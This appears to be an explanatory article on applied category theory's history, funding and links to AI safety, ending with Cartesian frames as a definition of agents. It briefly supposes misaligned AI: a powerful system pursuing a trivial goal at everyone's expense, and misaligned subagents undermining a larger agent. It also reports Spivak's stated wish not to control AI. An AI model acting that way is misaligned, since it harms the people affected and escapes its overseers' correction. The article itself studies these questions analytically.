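# Applied Category Theory in AI Safety: Its People, Funding and Results since 2019

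## What applied category theory is and how its community formed

Applied category theory uses category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things compose, to describe systems outside pure mathematics, such as databases, epidemics and controllers. The field gained its name, an annual conference, a journal and a research institute between about 2017 and 2019. Some of its practitioners then began working with AI safety researchers, first through meetings and private grants and later through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

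Applied category theory attracted safety researchers because it offered a mathematics for putting parts together. An engineer who has proved something about each component of a power grid, and who knows how the components connect, would like to conclude something about the whole grid. That inference isn't always sound, since two stable circuits can start to oscillate once each feeds into the other. Category theory offers a language for stating when such inferences are sound.

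### Categories, functors and open systems

A category consists of objects and of arrows, or morphisms, between them. For any arrow $f$ from $A$ to $B$ and any arrow $g$ from $B$ to $C$, there must be a composite arrow $g \circ f$ from $A$ to $C$. The standard definition, which Li, Patterson and colleagues (2025) give in *Compositional System Dynamics*, adds two conditions. Every object has an identity arrow that changes nothing when composed with another arrow, and a chain of three arrows has the same composite whichever neighbouring pair one composes first. The definition does not specify what the objects and arrows are, and much of the skill in applying it lies in choosing them.

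The causal diagrams that Li and colleagues study provide a small example of a category. Its objects could be three quantities in an epidemic: the number of infected people, the rate of new infections and the number of susceptible people. A link runs from one quantity to another that it directly affects, marked + if a rise in the first pushes the second up and − if it pushes the second down. More infected people mean more new infections (+), and new infections reduce the number of susceptible people (−). The arrows of the category are all the paths along these links, including a path of length zero at each object, which serves as its identity. Following the two links in turn gives a composite path from infected to susceptible people, and its sign is the product of the two signs, −. Adding a third link, from susceptible people back to new infections (+), creates a loop with sign −. This negative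 feedback is part of the reason an outbreak slows as fewer people remain to infect.

A functor is a translation from one category to another that respects composition. The two signs form a tiny category of their own, with one object and the arrows + and −, which compose by multiplication. Sending every path to its sign is a functor $F$, because

$$F(g \circ f) = F(g) \cdot F(f).$$

So a modeller who knows the sign of each direct link can work out the sign of any path. But the signs don't show how large each effect is, so if two paths between the same quantities have opposite signs, this functor doesn't determine which effect is larger.

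John Baez, a mathematical physicist at the University of California, Riverside, and one of the field's founders, treats functors as the basic way category theory captures "compositionality". Baez (2018), in *Compositionality*, uses the word to mean that one can determine the properties of a whole from the properties of its parts and how they fit together.

Most scientific models are closed, meaning that the modeller lists all the variables and nothing outside can affect them. An open system has an interface through which it and other systems affect each other. *Compositional Modeling with Stock and Flow Diagrams* (Baez, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to diagrams in which boxes ("stocks") hold quantities such as the number of infected people, and thick arrows ("flows") show people moving from box to box. An open diagram is an ordinary one together with two finite sets, $X$ and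 $Y$, and a function from each set to the stocks, which picks out the stocks that form the interface. An open diagram from $X$ to $Y$ can be composed with one from $Y$ to $Z$ by merging the stock that each element of $Y$ picks out in the first with the stock it picks out in the second. Open diagrams are then the arrows of a category whose objects are finite sets such as $X$ and $Y$.

A functor then turns each open diagram into differential equations. For each stock $s$ with value $x_s$,

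$$\frac{dx_s}{dt} = \sum_{f \text{ into } s} \varphi_f(x) \; - \sum_{f \text{ out of } s} \varphi_f(x),$$

where $\varphi_f$ gives the rate of flow $f$ from the current values of the stocks linked to it. Because this is a functor, one can glue first and then write down the equations, or write down equations for each piece and then combine them by adding the contributions to every shared stock. The answer is the same.

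With more than two pieces, it helps to draw a wiring diagram, which shows the component systems as boxes and their connections as wires, but not what is inside the boxes. In an undirected wiring diagram, a wire means that two boxes share a quantity. In a directed one, such as those in *Dependent Directed Wiring Diagrams for Composing Instantaneous Systems* (2025), a wire connects the out port of one box to the in port of another. A completed diagram can go inside a box of a larger diagram. Mathematicians call the algebra of this nesting an operad.

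Applied category theory suits problems where several people build a large model from pieces, where the same pieces appear repeatedly, or where one diagram needs more than one mathematical interpretation. It is less useful for a single isolated system that someone already understands, and modelers must still get the facts about each part from other sources.

### From quantum protocols to a research institute

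Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane created category theory in the 1940s to carry problems in topology over into algebra. Computer scientists had taken it up by the 1960s and physicists followed in the 1990s, as Baez recalled in a 2018 lecture, *What is Applied Category Theory?*

One line of applied work began in Oxford in 2004, when Abramsky and Coecke rewrote the usual axioms of quantum mechanics in categorical terms in *A categorical semantics of quantum protocols*. They could then describe protocols and prove them correct at that abstract level. One example is teleportation, which transfers a quantum state using an entangled pair and an ordinary message. Their calculation includes the ordinary message, which the standard treatment leaves outside the quantum formalism.

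Baez turned to applications because he was worried about the climate. In March 2011, on leave in Singapore, he called in *Network Theory (Part 1)* (2011) for a "green mathematics" that would interact with biology and ecology as fruitfully as older mathematics does with physics, though he allowed that it might not exist. He observed that electrical engineers, chemists and ecologists kept reinventing the same kinds of diagram, and that category theory treats diagrams as structures one can prove theorems about. The climate project did not go as planned, and Baez (2023) wrote in *Azimuth Project News* that he was not best suited to climate science or to leading a practical group outside academia, and that he did better at getting category theorists interested in practical things. One of those category theorists was his student Brendan Fong, who developed the gluing technique for open systems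 described above.

David Spivak, for many years a researcher at MIT, started with databases. Spivak's *Functorial Data Migration* (2010) treats the layout of a database as a category, with tables as objects and references from one table to another as arrows. The data are a functor that assigns each table its set of rows. A translation between two layouts then automatically gives a way to move data from one to the other. Li and colleagues use the same mechanism to convert one type of epidemic diagram into another.

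Researchers from these strands met at workshops, including ones at Dagstuhl in Germany in 2014 and at the US standards agency NIST in September 2015. The first international conference under the field's name ran at the Lorentz Center in Leiden from 30 April to 4 May 2018. Baez (2017) announced it in *Applied Category Theory 2018*, along with the Adjoint School, a training programme for newcomers. Up to 16 doctoral students and postdocs could join the 16 weeks of online seminars before the meeting, according to the Lorentz Center's *Applied Category Theory*. The conference has run every year since. The 2019 edition in Oxford drew about 70 submissions and 150 people, according to *Proceedings Applied Category Theory 2019* (2020). Fong, Nina Otter and Joshua Tan launched *Compositionality*, a journal free to both authors and readers, on 6 May 2018. Its first issue appeared in December 2019.

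The organisers of the Leiden meeting openly quoted in their proposal a complaint from Dagstuhl that people "see category theorists only as reconstructing the things they knew already". They answered that restating knowledge in a common form is how one moves it between disciplines. The complaint also held that good categorical definitions make the theorems trivial. Baez was less patient with it and saw no benefit in theorems being harder to prove. Steve Huntsman, who worked in industry, added that definitions were the whole attraction for him, since engineers often hand over ill-defined structures and somebody has to find out what they meant. Baez's and Huntsman's replies seem fair, but neither gives an outsider with a working model much reason to switch.

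Spivak and Fong incorporated the Topos Institute, a nonprofit based in Berkeley, in October 2019 after ten months of planning. Its stated purpose is to shape technology for public benefit through what its founders call the sciences of integration and connection. Its *Spring 2021 Report* (2021) lists three research themes: intelligence that arises from many interacting parts, a search tool for mathematics, and open-source software for scientific models.

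### Who paid for the field

Much of the early money in the United States came from the military. The first entry in Spivak's *Grants* is a 2008 proposal to the Navy's research office on databases and networks, and the Air Force's research office funded his work on interacting agents, starting with a 2012 proposal. NASA paid for a 2013 project with the manufacturer Honeywell on high-assurance safety claims for systems composed of smaller systems, similar to what ARIA later wanted for AI. Spivak's 2015 application to the civilian National Science Foundation failed. In Britain, the civilian research council EPSRC supported Coecke's work, according to the acknowledgments in his 2005 lecture notes *Kindergarten Quantum Mechanics*.

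In *Advancing the Design and Modeling of Complex Systems* (2015), DARPA, the US defence research agency, announced CASCADE, a programme on designing systems out of many changing parts. It listed category theory among the expertise it sought. In his CV, Baez lists a $549,742 subcontract that ran from August 2016 to August 2019.

The project went badly enough that Baez quit. He explained why in December 2020, in the comments on a blog post by Tom Leinster. The post, *The Lie of "It's Just Math"* (Leinster, 2020), had drawn attention to an article by Baez's student Jade Master urging mathematicians to refuse military money. Baez had joined partly because the first task was rescuing sailors who fell overboard in a yacht race, but the focus later moved to combat search and rescue. Perhaps the main reason he left, he wrote, was frustration. A "challenge team" set problems to be solved within months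 or sometimes hours, on the premise that Spivak's ideas about operads could be applied as they stood, but the ideas "weren't ready for such complex applications". The project did lead to new mathematics, including a theory of network models. Baez's account is better evidence of the state of the field around 2018 than most of the announcements, because it comes from an enthusiast.

The Topos Institute had raised $1.6 million by spring 2021. About $947,000 came from grants and contracts, including funding from the Air Force's research office. Foundations gave about $609,000, some of it from donors concerned with AI safety.

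### StockFlow, a test outside AI

Epidemiology is a better test of the tools, because there the category theorists wrote software for people who had no interest in category theory. James Fairbanks and Evan Patterson had built AlgebraicJulia, a set of programming packages for computing with categories. In October 2020 Patterson and Micah Halter used it to rebuild part of the UK's main COVID model from smaller pieces. The work attracted Nathaniel Osgood of the University of Saskatchewan, who was helping to run Canada's COVID models. He explained that disease modellers preferred stock and flow diagrams to the diagrams the group had been using, which led to a new package, StockFlow.

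Baez and colleagues had two complaints about existing tools. Modellers could combine two models only by passing data files between them or by building a third model by hand, and the software treated differential equations as the only proper way to interpret a diagram. To demonstrate their approach, they composed three small models. The first covered transmission, symptomatic illness and hospital care, the second covered vaccination, and the third covered infection without symptoms. Joining these along their shared stocks produced a single diagram and nine differential equations. The result was a simplified version of a model that Saskatchewan used for daily reporting and the Public Health Agency of Canada used weekly for all ten provinces. The demonstration therefore reconstructed something people already had, consistent with the Dagstuhl complaint, although its pieces were now reusable.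 The mathematics also requires a flow's formula to depend only on the stocks linked to that flow, which their 2022 software could not yet enforce.

A browser interface, ModelCollab, followed, and Baez (2023) stressed in *Categories for Epidemiology* that it requires no knowledge of category theory. The package also helps with splitting a population into groups, which usually requires changes throughout a model. The modeller draws the basic diagram and a separate diagram of, say, age groups, and labels the parts of each by type. The software then generates every combination whose types match. Li and colleagues show this by splitting a model of smoking into children, adults and seniors. By 2025 they could also read a diagram as a random process in which individuals move between boxes one at a time.

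Most of the intended users have not adopted the tools of applied category theory. StockFlow has yet to spread among epidemiologists, though Osgood teaches it to his students, as Wolchover reported in *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?* (2026). Amar Hadzihasanovic of Tallinn University of Technology told her that applied category theorists keep offering experts better-founded models, and the experts keep asking how long the rebuilding will take, because the investment comes long before the benefit. Climate scientists, who already have working models, have shown even less interest. Baez and colleagues had written in 2022 that one of the field's main challenges was to create useful software that its intended users embrace. The tools continued to attract funding, including a $5.8 million DARPA award to researchers in Florida for category-based modelling, with epidemics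 among the intended uses, according to the University of Florida's *UF researchers enhance defense readiness through the language of mathematics* (2022).

### Alignment and its missing definitions

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Most research on it is experimental. Researchers train a model, look for unwanted behaviour and change the training. Agent foundations is a smaller, more mathematical part of the subject, long associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Its researchers look for definitions of agents, goals and beliefs exact enough to support proofs, including proofs about systems nobody has built yet.

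Decision theory textbooks define an agent as something that receives observations and chooses actions to maximise the expected value of a utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical score. This definition takes the boundary between agent and environment as given, so it doesn't tell us how to find the agents in a world described only as physics. The boundary is also unclear for a program that runs on a computer inside the world it reasons about and that could copy or rewrite itself. Judging by behaviour alone is too permissive, because for any system one can write down a utility function that scores its exact behaviour highest. Even a rock would count as a perfect agent whose goal is to lie still. Extra conditions can exclude the rock, such as requiring that the system would act differently if its actions had different effects, or that its goal be much simpler to state than its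 behaviour. Researchers disagree about which conditions to impose, and whether thermostats, bacteria and companies count as agents depends on the choice.

Abstraction, which means describing something coarsely by keeping what matters and dropping the rest, causes a similar problem. People care about friends and forests rather than atoms, so any goal they give an AI system refers to a coarse description of the world, and the system's own coarse description may differ from theirs. For stock and flow diagrams, Baez and colleagues have an exact test of whether a coarse description is faithful to a finer one. In their example, an epidemic model with separate boxes for recovered and dead people is mapped to a simpler model with a single box, "removed". The map is a valid arrow between models only if the rate of removal in the simple model equals the sum of the rates of recovery and death in the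 detailed one. (StockFlow in 2022 did not yet support such maps between open diagrams.) This test applies once someone has chosen the boxes, but there was no agreed rule for finding them in a neural network or in the physical world at large.

Some category theorists had already been working on closely related questions with funding from other sources. Spivak's 2012 Air Force proposal was about how agents interact to form higher-level agents, and Spivak (2018) counted corporations, governments and militaries as agents in *A Category-Theoretic Approach to Agent Interaction*. When he and Fong set up the Topos Institute, they put Ed Kmett, a senior researcher at MIRI, on its founding board. The institute dates its "official" start to January 2021 in *Seminars and workshops so far* (2021), and within months it had brought applied category theorists and AI safety researchers together at a summit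 called Finding the Right Abstractions.

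## The meetings and private grants that joined the two fields

The summit took place by video on six mornings over three weeks in May 2021. It grew out of earlier exchanges between MIRI and the Topos Institute. Spivak organised it with Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, and Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker attached to the Centre for Effective Altruism, gave $50,000 for it. The fund had backed this combination of subjects once before. Its *August 2019* (2019) lists a $30,000 grant to Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, later one of the summit's lecturers, to work on self-reference in AI safety using category theory and related mathematics.

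In *Finding the Right Abstractions* (2021), the Topos Institute called the occasion a "hammer and nail situation". Category theorists had tools for building abstractions and wanted important problems to use them on, while many safety researchers felt they lacked good abstractions for intelligence, agency and optimisation. The image is usually a warning, but the organisers seem to have used it cheerfully.

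The organisers sent out introductory videos before the first session. Two were lectures by Spivak on category theory. A third was a conversation between Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, and David Dalrymple about the main concerns of AI safety and where category theory might help with them. Tallinn became the largest private AI safety donor to Topos, and Dalrymple later designed ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme.

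The organisers also engaged a category theorist, Joseph Hirsh, as recorder. He moved between conversations and wrote them up in *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary*, where he listed what each side had come to discuss. The safety researchers, from MIRI, two university centres and a company called Pactum AI, wanted to know how to control the existential risk from AI, how to prove causation from statistics alone, and what abstraction is. The category theorists' list included "What is a thing?" and "What makes something alive?" Some questions overlapped, but on the whole the safety researchers had brought problems, while the category theorists wanted to analyse concepts.

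### What the lecturers proposed

There were fourteen lectures of 20 or 40 minutes. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, addressed the question of how to find the right coarse description of a system when nobody has chosen the boxes in advance. He proposed that an abstraction of something is the information about it that still matters far away. Take a probabilistic model with many variables, each directly linked only to its neighbours. Most of the detail in one region washes out before it reaches distant regions. A summary $f$ of the nearby variables keeps everything that matters at a distance if

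$$P(X_{\text{far}} \mid X_{\text{near}}) = P(X_{\text{far}} \mid f(X_{\text{near}})).$$

Someone who knows the summary can predict the distant variables as well as someone who knows every detail. A wheel contains an enormous number of atoms, but its position, speed, shape and stiffness are nearly enough to predict its effect on the road a mile further on. Wentworth argued that most everyday human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that alien minds with similar data would therefore probably use them too. If he is right, an AI system's concepts may resemble ours without anyone designing them to. But someone must still decide which variables count as distant, and a creature that handled the world molecule by molecule might choose differently and end up with different concepts.

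Garrabrant's lecture was about causation. The standard theory, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, starts from a given list of variables. Garrabrant instead starts with a finite set of possible worlds and looks for a way to factor it into a list of questions, such that every combination of answers picks out exactly one world. He called the set together with its factorisation a finite factored set. Any variable defined on those worlds has a history, which is the smallest set of questions whose answers determine its value. One variable comes before another if its history is contained in the other's and is smaller.

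A small example shows how this can extract a causal order from statistics. Suppose a sensor reports whether a door is open. Let $X$ be the state of the door, $Y$ the sensor's reading and $Z$ whether the reading is wrong. The door is open 20% of the time, and the sensor is wrong 10% of the time whether the door is open or shut. $X$ and $Y$ are correlated, but that correlation alone doesn't tell us which of them comes first. However, $X$ and $Z$ are independent, which suggests that their histories have no question in common:

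$$h(X) \cap h(Z) = \varnothing.$$

Anyone who knows the reading and whether it is wrong can work out the state of the door, so

$$h(X) \subseteq h(Y) \cup h(Z).$$

Together these give $h(X) \subseteq h(Y)$. The same argument gives $h(Z) \subseteq h(Y)$, so $h(Y)$ is the larger history and the door comes before the reading. The argument doesn't work with $X$ and $Y$ swapped, because $Y$ and $Z$ are not independent. The sensor is wrong about 31% of the time when it reports an open door, but only 3% of the time when it reports a closed one.

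The method depends on considering $Z$, a variable that someone who started with only "door" and "reading" might never have written down. It also assumes that $X$ and $Z$ are independent because of the structure of the world and not because the numbers happen to coincide. If the door happened to be open exactly half the time, the reading would be independent of the error too, and the method could no longer put the door and the reading in order.

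Two lecturers from the category theory side discussed what it means for a model to be about something. One of them, David Jaz Myers, compared three attitudes to reality. In the first, there is one model, and whatever it contains is real. In the second, there are many equivalent models, and whatever stays the same across them is real, much as a physicist treats different coordinate systems. In the third, which he called local realism, the models are not equivalent, and part of the mathematics is keeping track of how they disagree. The tool for this is a sheaf, which assigns data to each region and specifies when data from overlapping regions fit together. Data can pass every local check and still be inconsistent as a whole. For example, one surveyor might report that hill B is ten metres higher than hill A, another that C is ten metres higher than B, and a third that A is ten metres higher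 than C. Each report is plausible on its own, but no set of heights satisfies all three. The 30-metre discrepancy around the loop is the kind of obstruction that mathematicians measure with cohomology.

Sophie Libkind's framework handled both directed and undirected wiring, so systems could pass signals to one another and also share a quantity, as two species do when they graze the same field. She ended by conjecturing that a "thing" is a system that interacts with other things mostly by passing signals. That would be one way to define where an agent stops and its environment starts, but "mostly" would need a definition before anyone could test the conjecture.

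In another lecture, Baez argued that a mobile phone is not a Turing machine, because a Turing machine gets all its input at the start, while a phone keeps receiving it. He thought that describing intelligent systems and organisms requires the mathematics of open systems for the same reason. Stuart Armstrong connected his generalised models to Garrabrant's earlier work on Cartesian frames, and Toby St. Clere Smithe sketched a categorical account of agents that learn and act. Kristjan Korjus of Pactum AI described software that negotiates with a company's suppliers by making offers that differ as much as possible from one another but are worth the same to the company. Critch asked how to ensure that the teams behind AI breakthroughs have considered the risks beforehand.

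Wentworth and Garrabrant, the two lecturers who came closest to turning a safety question into a usable definition, were both alignment researchers. Category theory neatly describes a finite factored set as a kind of mirror image of a set with a partition, but the door example needs only sets and probabilities.

### Spivak's objection to utility functions

Spivak did not want to start from the textbook agent that maximises expected utility. In *Cultivating Strategies*, Spivak (2021) pointed out that a utility function has to be defined on a space of possibilities, and asked what that space is and what its axes are if it has ten thousand dimensions. A person's sense of what could happen grows out of dealings with parents, neighbours and the wider world, and he thought that process should be explained before anyone puts numbers on its results. He also objected to the word "utility", which means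 usefulness, and asked what the usefulness was for.

The objection doesn't show that expected utility theory is wrong, because the theory takes a set of outcomes as given and works for any such set, with or without axes. But it does raise a good point for alignment researchers, who can't always take the outcomes as given. An AI system that learns may replace its model of the world with a better one, and a utility function over the old outcomes doesn't by itself determine how the system should rank the new ones.

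Spivak's alternative to utility was much less definite. He suggested that living things survive by finding ways to use up available energy, and that they keep and improve the ones that work. Genes store some of these strategies and cultures store others. An agent might then be the activity of cultivating such strategies, and utility would be the agent's own rough understanding of what helps it to continue. To formalize this, he pointed to polynomial functors, a piece of category theory that can describe a system whose interface changes with its internal state, as a person's does when they close their eyes. He told the audience that he would be done if he knew what the title of his talk meant mathematically, and that he was still missing an account of what drives the whole process.

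The proposal also departs from the usual aims of AI safety. Spivak expected AI to develop as a collective intelligence running through human activity. He thought this could still be very dangerous, but said he did not want to control it. He hoped that an AI system that cultivated good strategies could flourish alongside people without a struggle. His account gives little reason to expect this, because a system could be excellent at acquiring and refining strategies and still be terrible for everyone around it. Spivak said his definition would separate an agent from a fire and "maybe even cancer", but a safety researcher would want to know whether it does rule out cancer before relying on it.

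### What the recorder heard between the lectures

Hirsh judged the summit very successful at bringing the two communities together. One small group was still talking more than five hours after the last lecture ended. But he noticed that in many conversations a safety researcher would pose a problem and someone else, often a category theorist, would question its main concept. When a safety researcher spoke of controlling AI, someone asked whether a thermostat controls the temperature of the room or the temperature controls the thermostat, a question that also appears in Spivak's slides. Someone answered the worry that a powerful AI might pursue a trivial goal at everyone's expense by asking whether a large company that maximises profit already does this. In a discussion of how to build truthful AI, someone claimed that no model is true. The safety researcher objected that the earth really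 isn't flat and that the examples he cared about seemed clear enough.

Hirsh wrote that he sympathised philosophically with the category theorists, but that it must be frustrating "to be heckled in this way" while working on an urgent problem. In most of the conversations, he heard the category theorists question a concept but make no explicit attempt to supply tools for the problem behind it. He was one listener and he condensed the exchanges he reported, so his account is only an impression. But his criticism is easier to believe because the organisers had hired him and he belonged to the group he was criticising.

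He did think there was a constructive idea behind the heckling. Mathematicians have often resolved a paradox by dropping the assumption that a concept applies everywhere and adding structure that specifies where it does. Russell's paradox comes from assuming that any description picks out a set, including "the set of all sets that don't contain themselves". Mathematicians usually avoid it by listing the permitted ways of building new sets from old ones. Likewise, some shapes are so jagged that no one can consistently assign them a volume, so in measure theory mathematicians specify in advance which sets they will measure. He suggested that one could perhaps treat truth, control and intelligence in the same way.

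The analogy is attractive but loose. Russell had a short derivation that showed exactly where the old theory broke, and nobody has anything like that for "control". Hirsh's third example, Gödel's incompleteness theorems, fits less well than the other two. He presented them as a difficulty that comes from assuming every statement is either true or false, but versions of the theorems also hold for systems of arithmetic without this assumption. His best example from the summit was Garrabrant, who had made the choice of variables part of the structure instead of taking the variables as given, and got new results about causation by doing so.

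Hirsh proposed a second summit, called Testing the Right Abstractions, at which the two groups would try the ideas on actual problems. The first summit's influence can be traced mainly through people's later work. Myers and Libkind developed the double operadic theory of systems, a framework for joining open systems and comparing models of them, and Dalrymple's programme at ARIA gave category theory a specific use in AI safety. It is hard to say how much of this the summit caused, since Topos and MIRI were in contact before it.

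### How Tallinn's money reached Topos

Private donors interested in AI safety had begun supporting Topos before the summit. Most of this money came from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for him and a few other donors. The fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists $151,000 from Tallinn and $144,000 from Jed McCaleb, both labelled "conditional support". Almost all later funding was general support, which Topos could spend as it liked.

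The fund makes most of its decisions through the S-Process, short for "simulation process". The organisers recruit a panel of recommenders, usually six in the early rounds. For each applicant, each recommender draws up a marginal value function, an estimate of how much good the next dollar would do given how much the applicant already has. For example, the first $100,000 might keep a small institute open, while the fifth $100,000 would be useful but not essential. An algorithm then lets the recommenders take turns allocating some of the money, each time to the applicant for whom the recommender's function gives the next dollar the highest value. The recommenders discuss the result, revise their functions and run the algorithm again. The donor decides how much to defer to each recommender and can make final adjustments (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

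Letting recommenders direct money in turn gives a different result from averaging their opinions. Suppose three recommenders have $200,000 each to direct, and one thinks a mathematics institute is the best use of money anywhere while the other two see no value in it. The institute gets up to $200,000, whereas it might get nothing if the fund ranked applicants by average score. The fund says it designed the system to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about. That suits a speculative field like this one, but it makes a grant weak evidence of what the whole panel believed.

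Applicants can also receive a "speculation grant" before the round finishes. If the panel later recommends a larger amount, the fund pays the difference. If it recommends less, the applicant keeps the speculation grant but gets nothing further. The table lists the awards to Topos, including speculation grants, and compares each with the total for its round.

| Round | Award to Topos | Donor | Purpose | Share of round |
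|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, second half | $295,000 | Tallinn and McCaleb | Conditional support | 8.1% |
| 2021, second half | $450,000 | Tallinn | General support | 4.7% |
| 2022, first half | $397,000 | Tallinn | General support | 4.9% |
| 2022, second half | $653,000 | Tallinn | General support | 6.5% |
| 2023, first half | $69,000 | Tallinn or the Future of Life Institute | General support | 0.3% |
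| 2023, second half | $70,000 | Tallinn | General support | 0.3% |
| 2024 | $213,000 | Tallinn | General support | 1.1% |
| 2024, Initiative Committee | $300,000 | Tallinn | CatColab development | – |
| 2024, Initiative Committee | $100,000 | Tallinn | General support | – |
| 2025 | $220,000 | Tallinn | General support | 0.6% |

The awards add up to $2,767,000. The S-Process amounts are recommendations, and the fund warns that donors don't always complete the grants. Topos must also raise matching money from others to receive $20,000 of the 2025 sum. The shares are based on the total for each funding round in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, except for 2025, where the total is the sum recommended.

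The Survival and Flourishing Fund's support for Topos peaked in 2022, at just over $1 million across two rounds. In the first half of 2023 the fund distributed about twice as much as in the previous round, but its award to Topos fell by almost 90%. The largest award in its *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) was $3,247,000 for the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In the second half of the year the panel valued Topos at only $4,000, but Topos received $70,000 because a speculation grant had already been made. The fund gave no reasons for the cuts. One guess is that it shifted towards work on the models companies were building, since the cuts came soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

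Support recovered in 2024, but it came from a small group of recommenders. By then the Survival and Flourishing Fund had divided its recommenders into a six-person main track and two specialised three-person tracks, called Fairness and Freedom. It had also added a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's views. The *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) attributes the entire $213,000 for Topos to the Freedom Track. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $211,000 from Freedom Track recommenders and $7,000 from the main track. In that round, Wentworth got $258,000 for research under his own direction, slightly more than the whole institute.

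Topos received two grants in 2024 by another route, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Initiative Committee, which takes no applications and approaches the people it wants to support. The fund's *Initiative Committee* describes a group made up of Tallinn, two advisers and between two and five anonymous voters. One grant was $100,000 for general support. The other, $300,000 to develop a web-based modelling tool called CatColab, was the largest single grant that year and the only one in the series for a named project.

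One of the committee's two advisers is Critch, who had helped to organise the summit. *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) shows that in early 2021 Tallinn gave $898,000 for Critch's own work at Berkeley and $675,000 to the Long-Term Future Fund, which had funded the summit. *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists another $1,417,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund. Garrabrant sat on the panel that recommended the $653,000 for Topos, according to *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2022), but SFF doesn't publish who backed which applicant, so he may have had nothing to do with it. Such overlap is unsurprising in a small field, and SFF is open about relying on people its donors trust. Still, the ten awards look more like the continuing interest of one donor and a handful of advisers than ten independent judgements that category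 theory helps with AI safety.

Commercial investors have put in far more than the total in the table, for different reasons. Symbolica, a start-up that set out to build AI models on category theory, raised $2 million and then about $30 million, and the second sum is roughly ten times that total. VERSES, a company that builds AI systems on theories of how brains predict their surroundings, hired Smithe.

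## Categorical definitions of an agent

The textbook definition of an agent assumes that the boundary between the agent and its environment is already given. Several researchers have used category theory to try to define agents with fewer assumptions. Garrabrant began with an agent's choices, Smithe with its interface, and a group of four that included Nathaniel Virgo and Martin Biehl with its beliefs. All of them ran into a version of the rock problem, which is that a definition broad enough to include every agent tends to include objects such as rocks too.

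### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant published the theory of Cartesian frames on the AI Alignment Forum in 2020, as a MIRI researcher. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, then presented part of it to philosophers. A frame starts from a set $W$ of possible worlds. It consists of a set $A$ of options open to the agent, a set $E$ of states the environment might be in, and a function that gives the world resulting from each combination:

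$$\cdot : A \times E \to W.$$

If the sets are small, a table can represent the frame, with a row for each option and a column for each state of the environment. Garrabrant's opening post, *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, uses an umbrella as an example. In a simplified version, the agent takes or leaves the umbrella, the weather is rain or sun, and the worlds differ only in whether the agent ends up dry or wet.

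| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Take** | dry | dry |
| **Leave** | wet | dry |

An agent can ensure a property if at least one of its options leads to that property whatever the environment does. Writing $S$ for the set of worlds that have the property, the condition is that some $a \in A$ satisfies

$$a \cdot e \in S \quad \text{for every } e \in E.$$

Both entries in the "take" row are dry, so this agent can ensure "dry". It can't prevent "dry", because that would need a row with no dry entries, and someone who leaves the umbrella at home still stays dry in the sun. In Garrabrant's terms, an agent controls a property if it can both ensure and prevent it, so this agent doesn't control whether it stays dry. In his own version, the worlds record the umbrella and the weather separately, and the agent does control whether it has the umbrella.

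In a frame, which contains no sensors, an agent can observe a property if, for any two options $a$ and $b$, it also has an option that amounts to "$a$ if the property holds, $b$ if it doesn't". For example, someone whose only options are to take an umbrella or leave it can't observe rain in this sense. Looking out of the window first would let them observe it by adding the options "take it only if it rains" and "take it only if it's sunny".

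The category theory comes in when one compares frames. A morphism from $(A, E, \cdot)$ to $(B, F, \star)$ is a pair of functions, $g: A \to B$ and $h: F \to E$, such that

$$g(a) \star f = a \cdot h(f) \quad \text{for all } a \in A,\ f \in F.$$

A morphism from one frame to another maps the first agent's options to the second's and the second frame's environments back to the first's, so that the resulting worlds match. Roughly, if there is a morphism, the second agent can do whatever the first can. For example, there is a morphism from the person who decides without seeing the weather to the person who looks out of the window, in which $g$ sends "take" to "always take" and "leave" to "always leave", and $h$ sends each kind of weather to itself. If the worlds record both umbrella and weather, there is no morphism back, because the person who can't see the weather has no option that matches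 "take it only if it rains".

With the coarser worlds, the difference disappears. "Take it only if it rains" gives dry in both columns, the same as always taking it, and "take it only if it's sunny" gives the same results as always leaving it. Deleting the duplicate rows makes the two tables identical, so the frames are mathematically equivalent. Whether looking out of the window gives the agent any new power therefore depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Garrabrant uses functors between fine and coarse worlds to keep track of this.

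The theory's first notable theorem is that an agent can't observe anything it controls, provided the environment has at least one possible state. In the umbrella example, suppose the agent could observe "dry". It would then have the option "leave the umbrella if I end up dry, take it if I end up wet". In the rain, it couldn't end up dry, because it would have left the umbrella and got wet. It couldn't end up wet either, because it would have taken the umbrella and stayed dry. The same contradiction appears whenever the agent's choice affects the property in some state of the environment, which is always true of a property it controls. Garrabrant accepts the odd consequence that an agent with complete control over the world observes nothing, while a bystander with a single option observes everything, because it has no two options to choose between.

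The main attraction for alignment is a precise definition of a subagent. A sales department is a subagent of its company, and a personal assistant may be a subagent of both. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest using frames to study how much a misaligned subagent can reduce the larger agent's chances of success, and which subagents are most important to keep aligned. They also treat a person who has made a commitment, and so has fewer options, as a subagent of the same person before the commitment.

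Combining subagents into a team is harder than splitting an agent into subagents. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind who summarised the theory in the *Alignment Newsletter*, gave the example of Alice and Bob, who can each press a red button. As a team, they fully control whether anyone presses it. In each one's individual frame, the other is part of the environment. These two frames aren't enough to recover the team's frame, because the environment might also contain a third person, Charlie, who can press the button. The problem goes away if the worlds record who pressed it.

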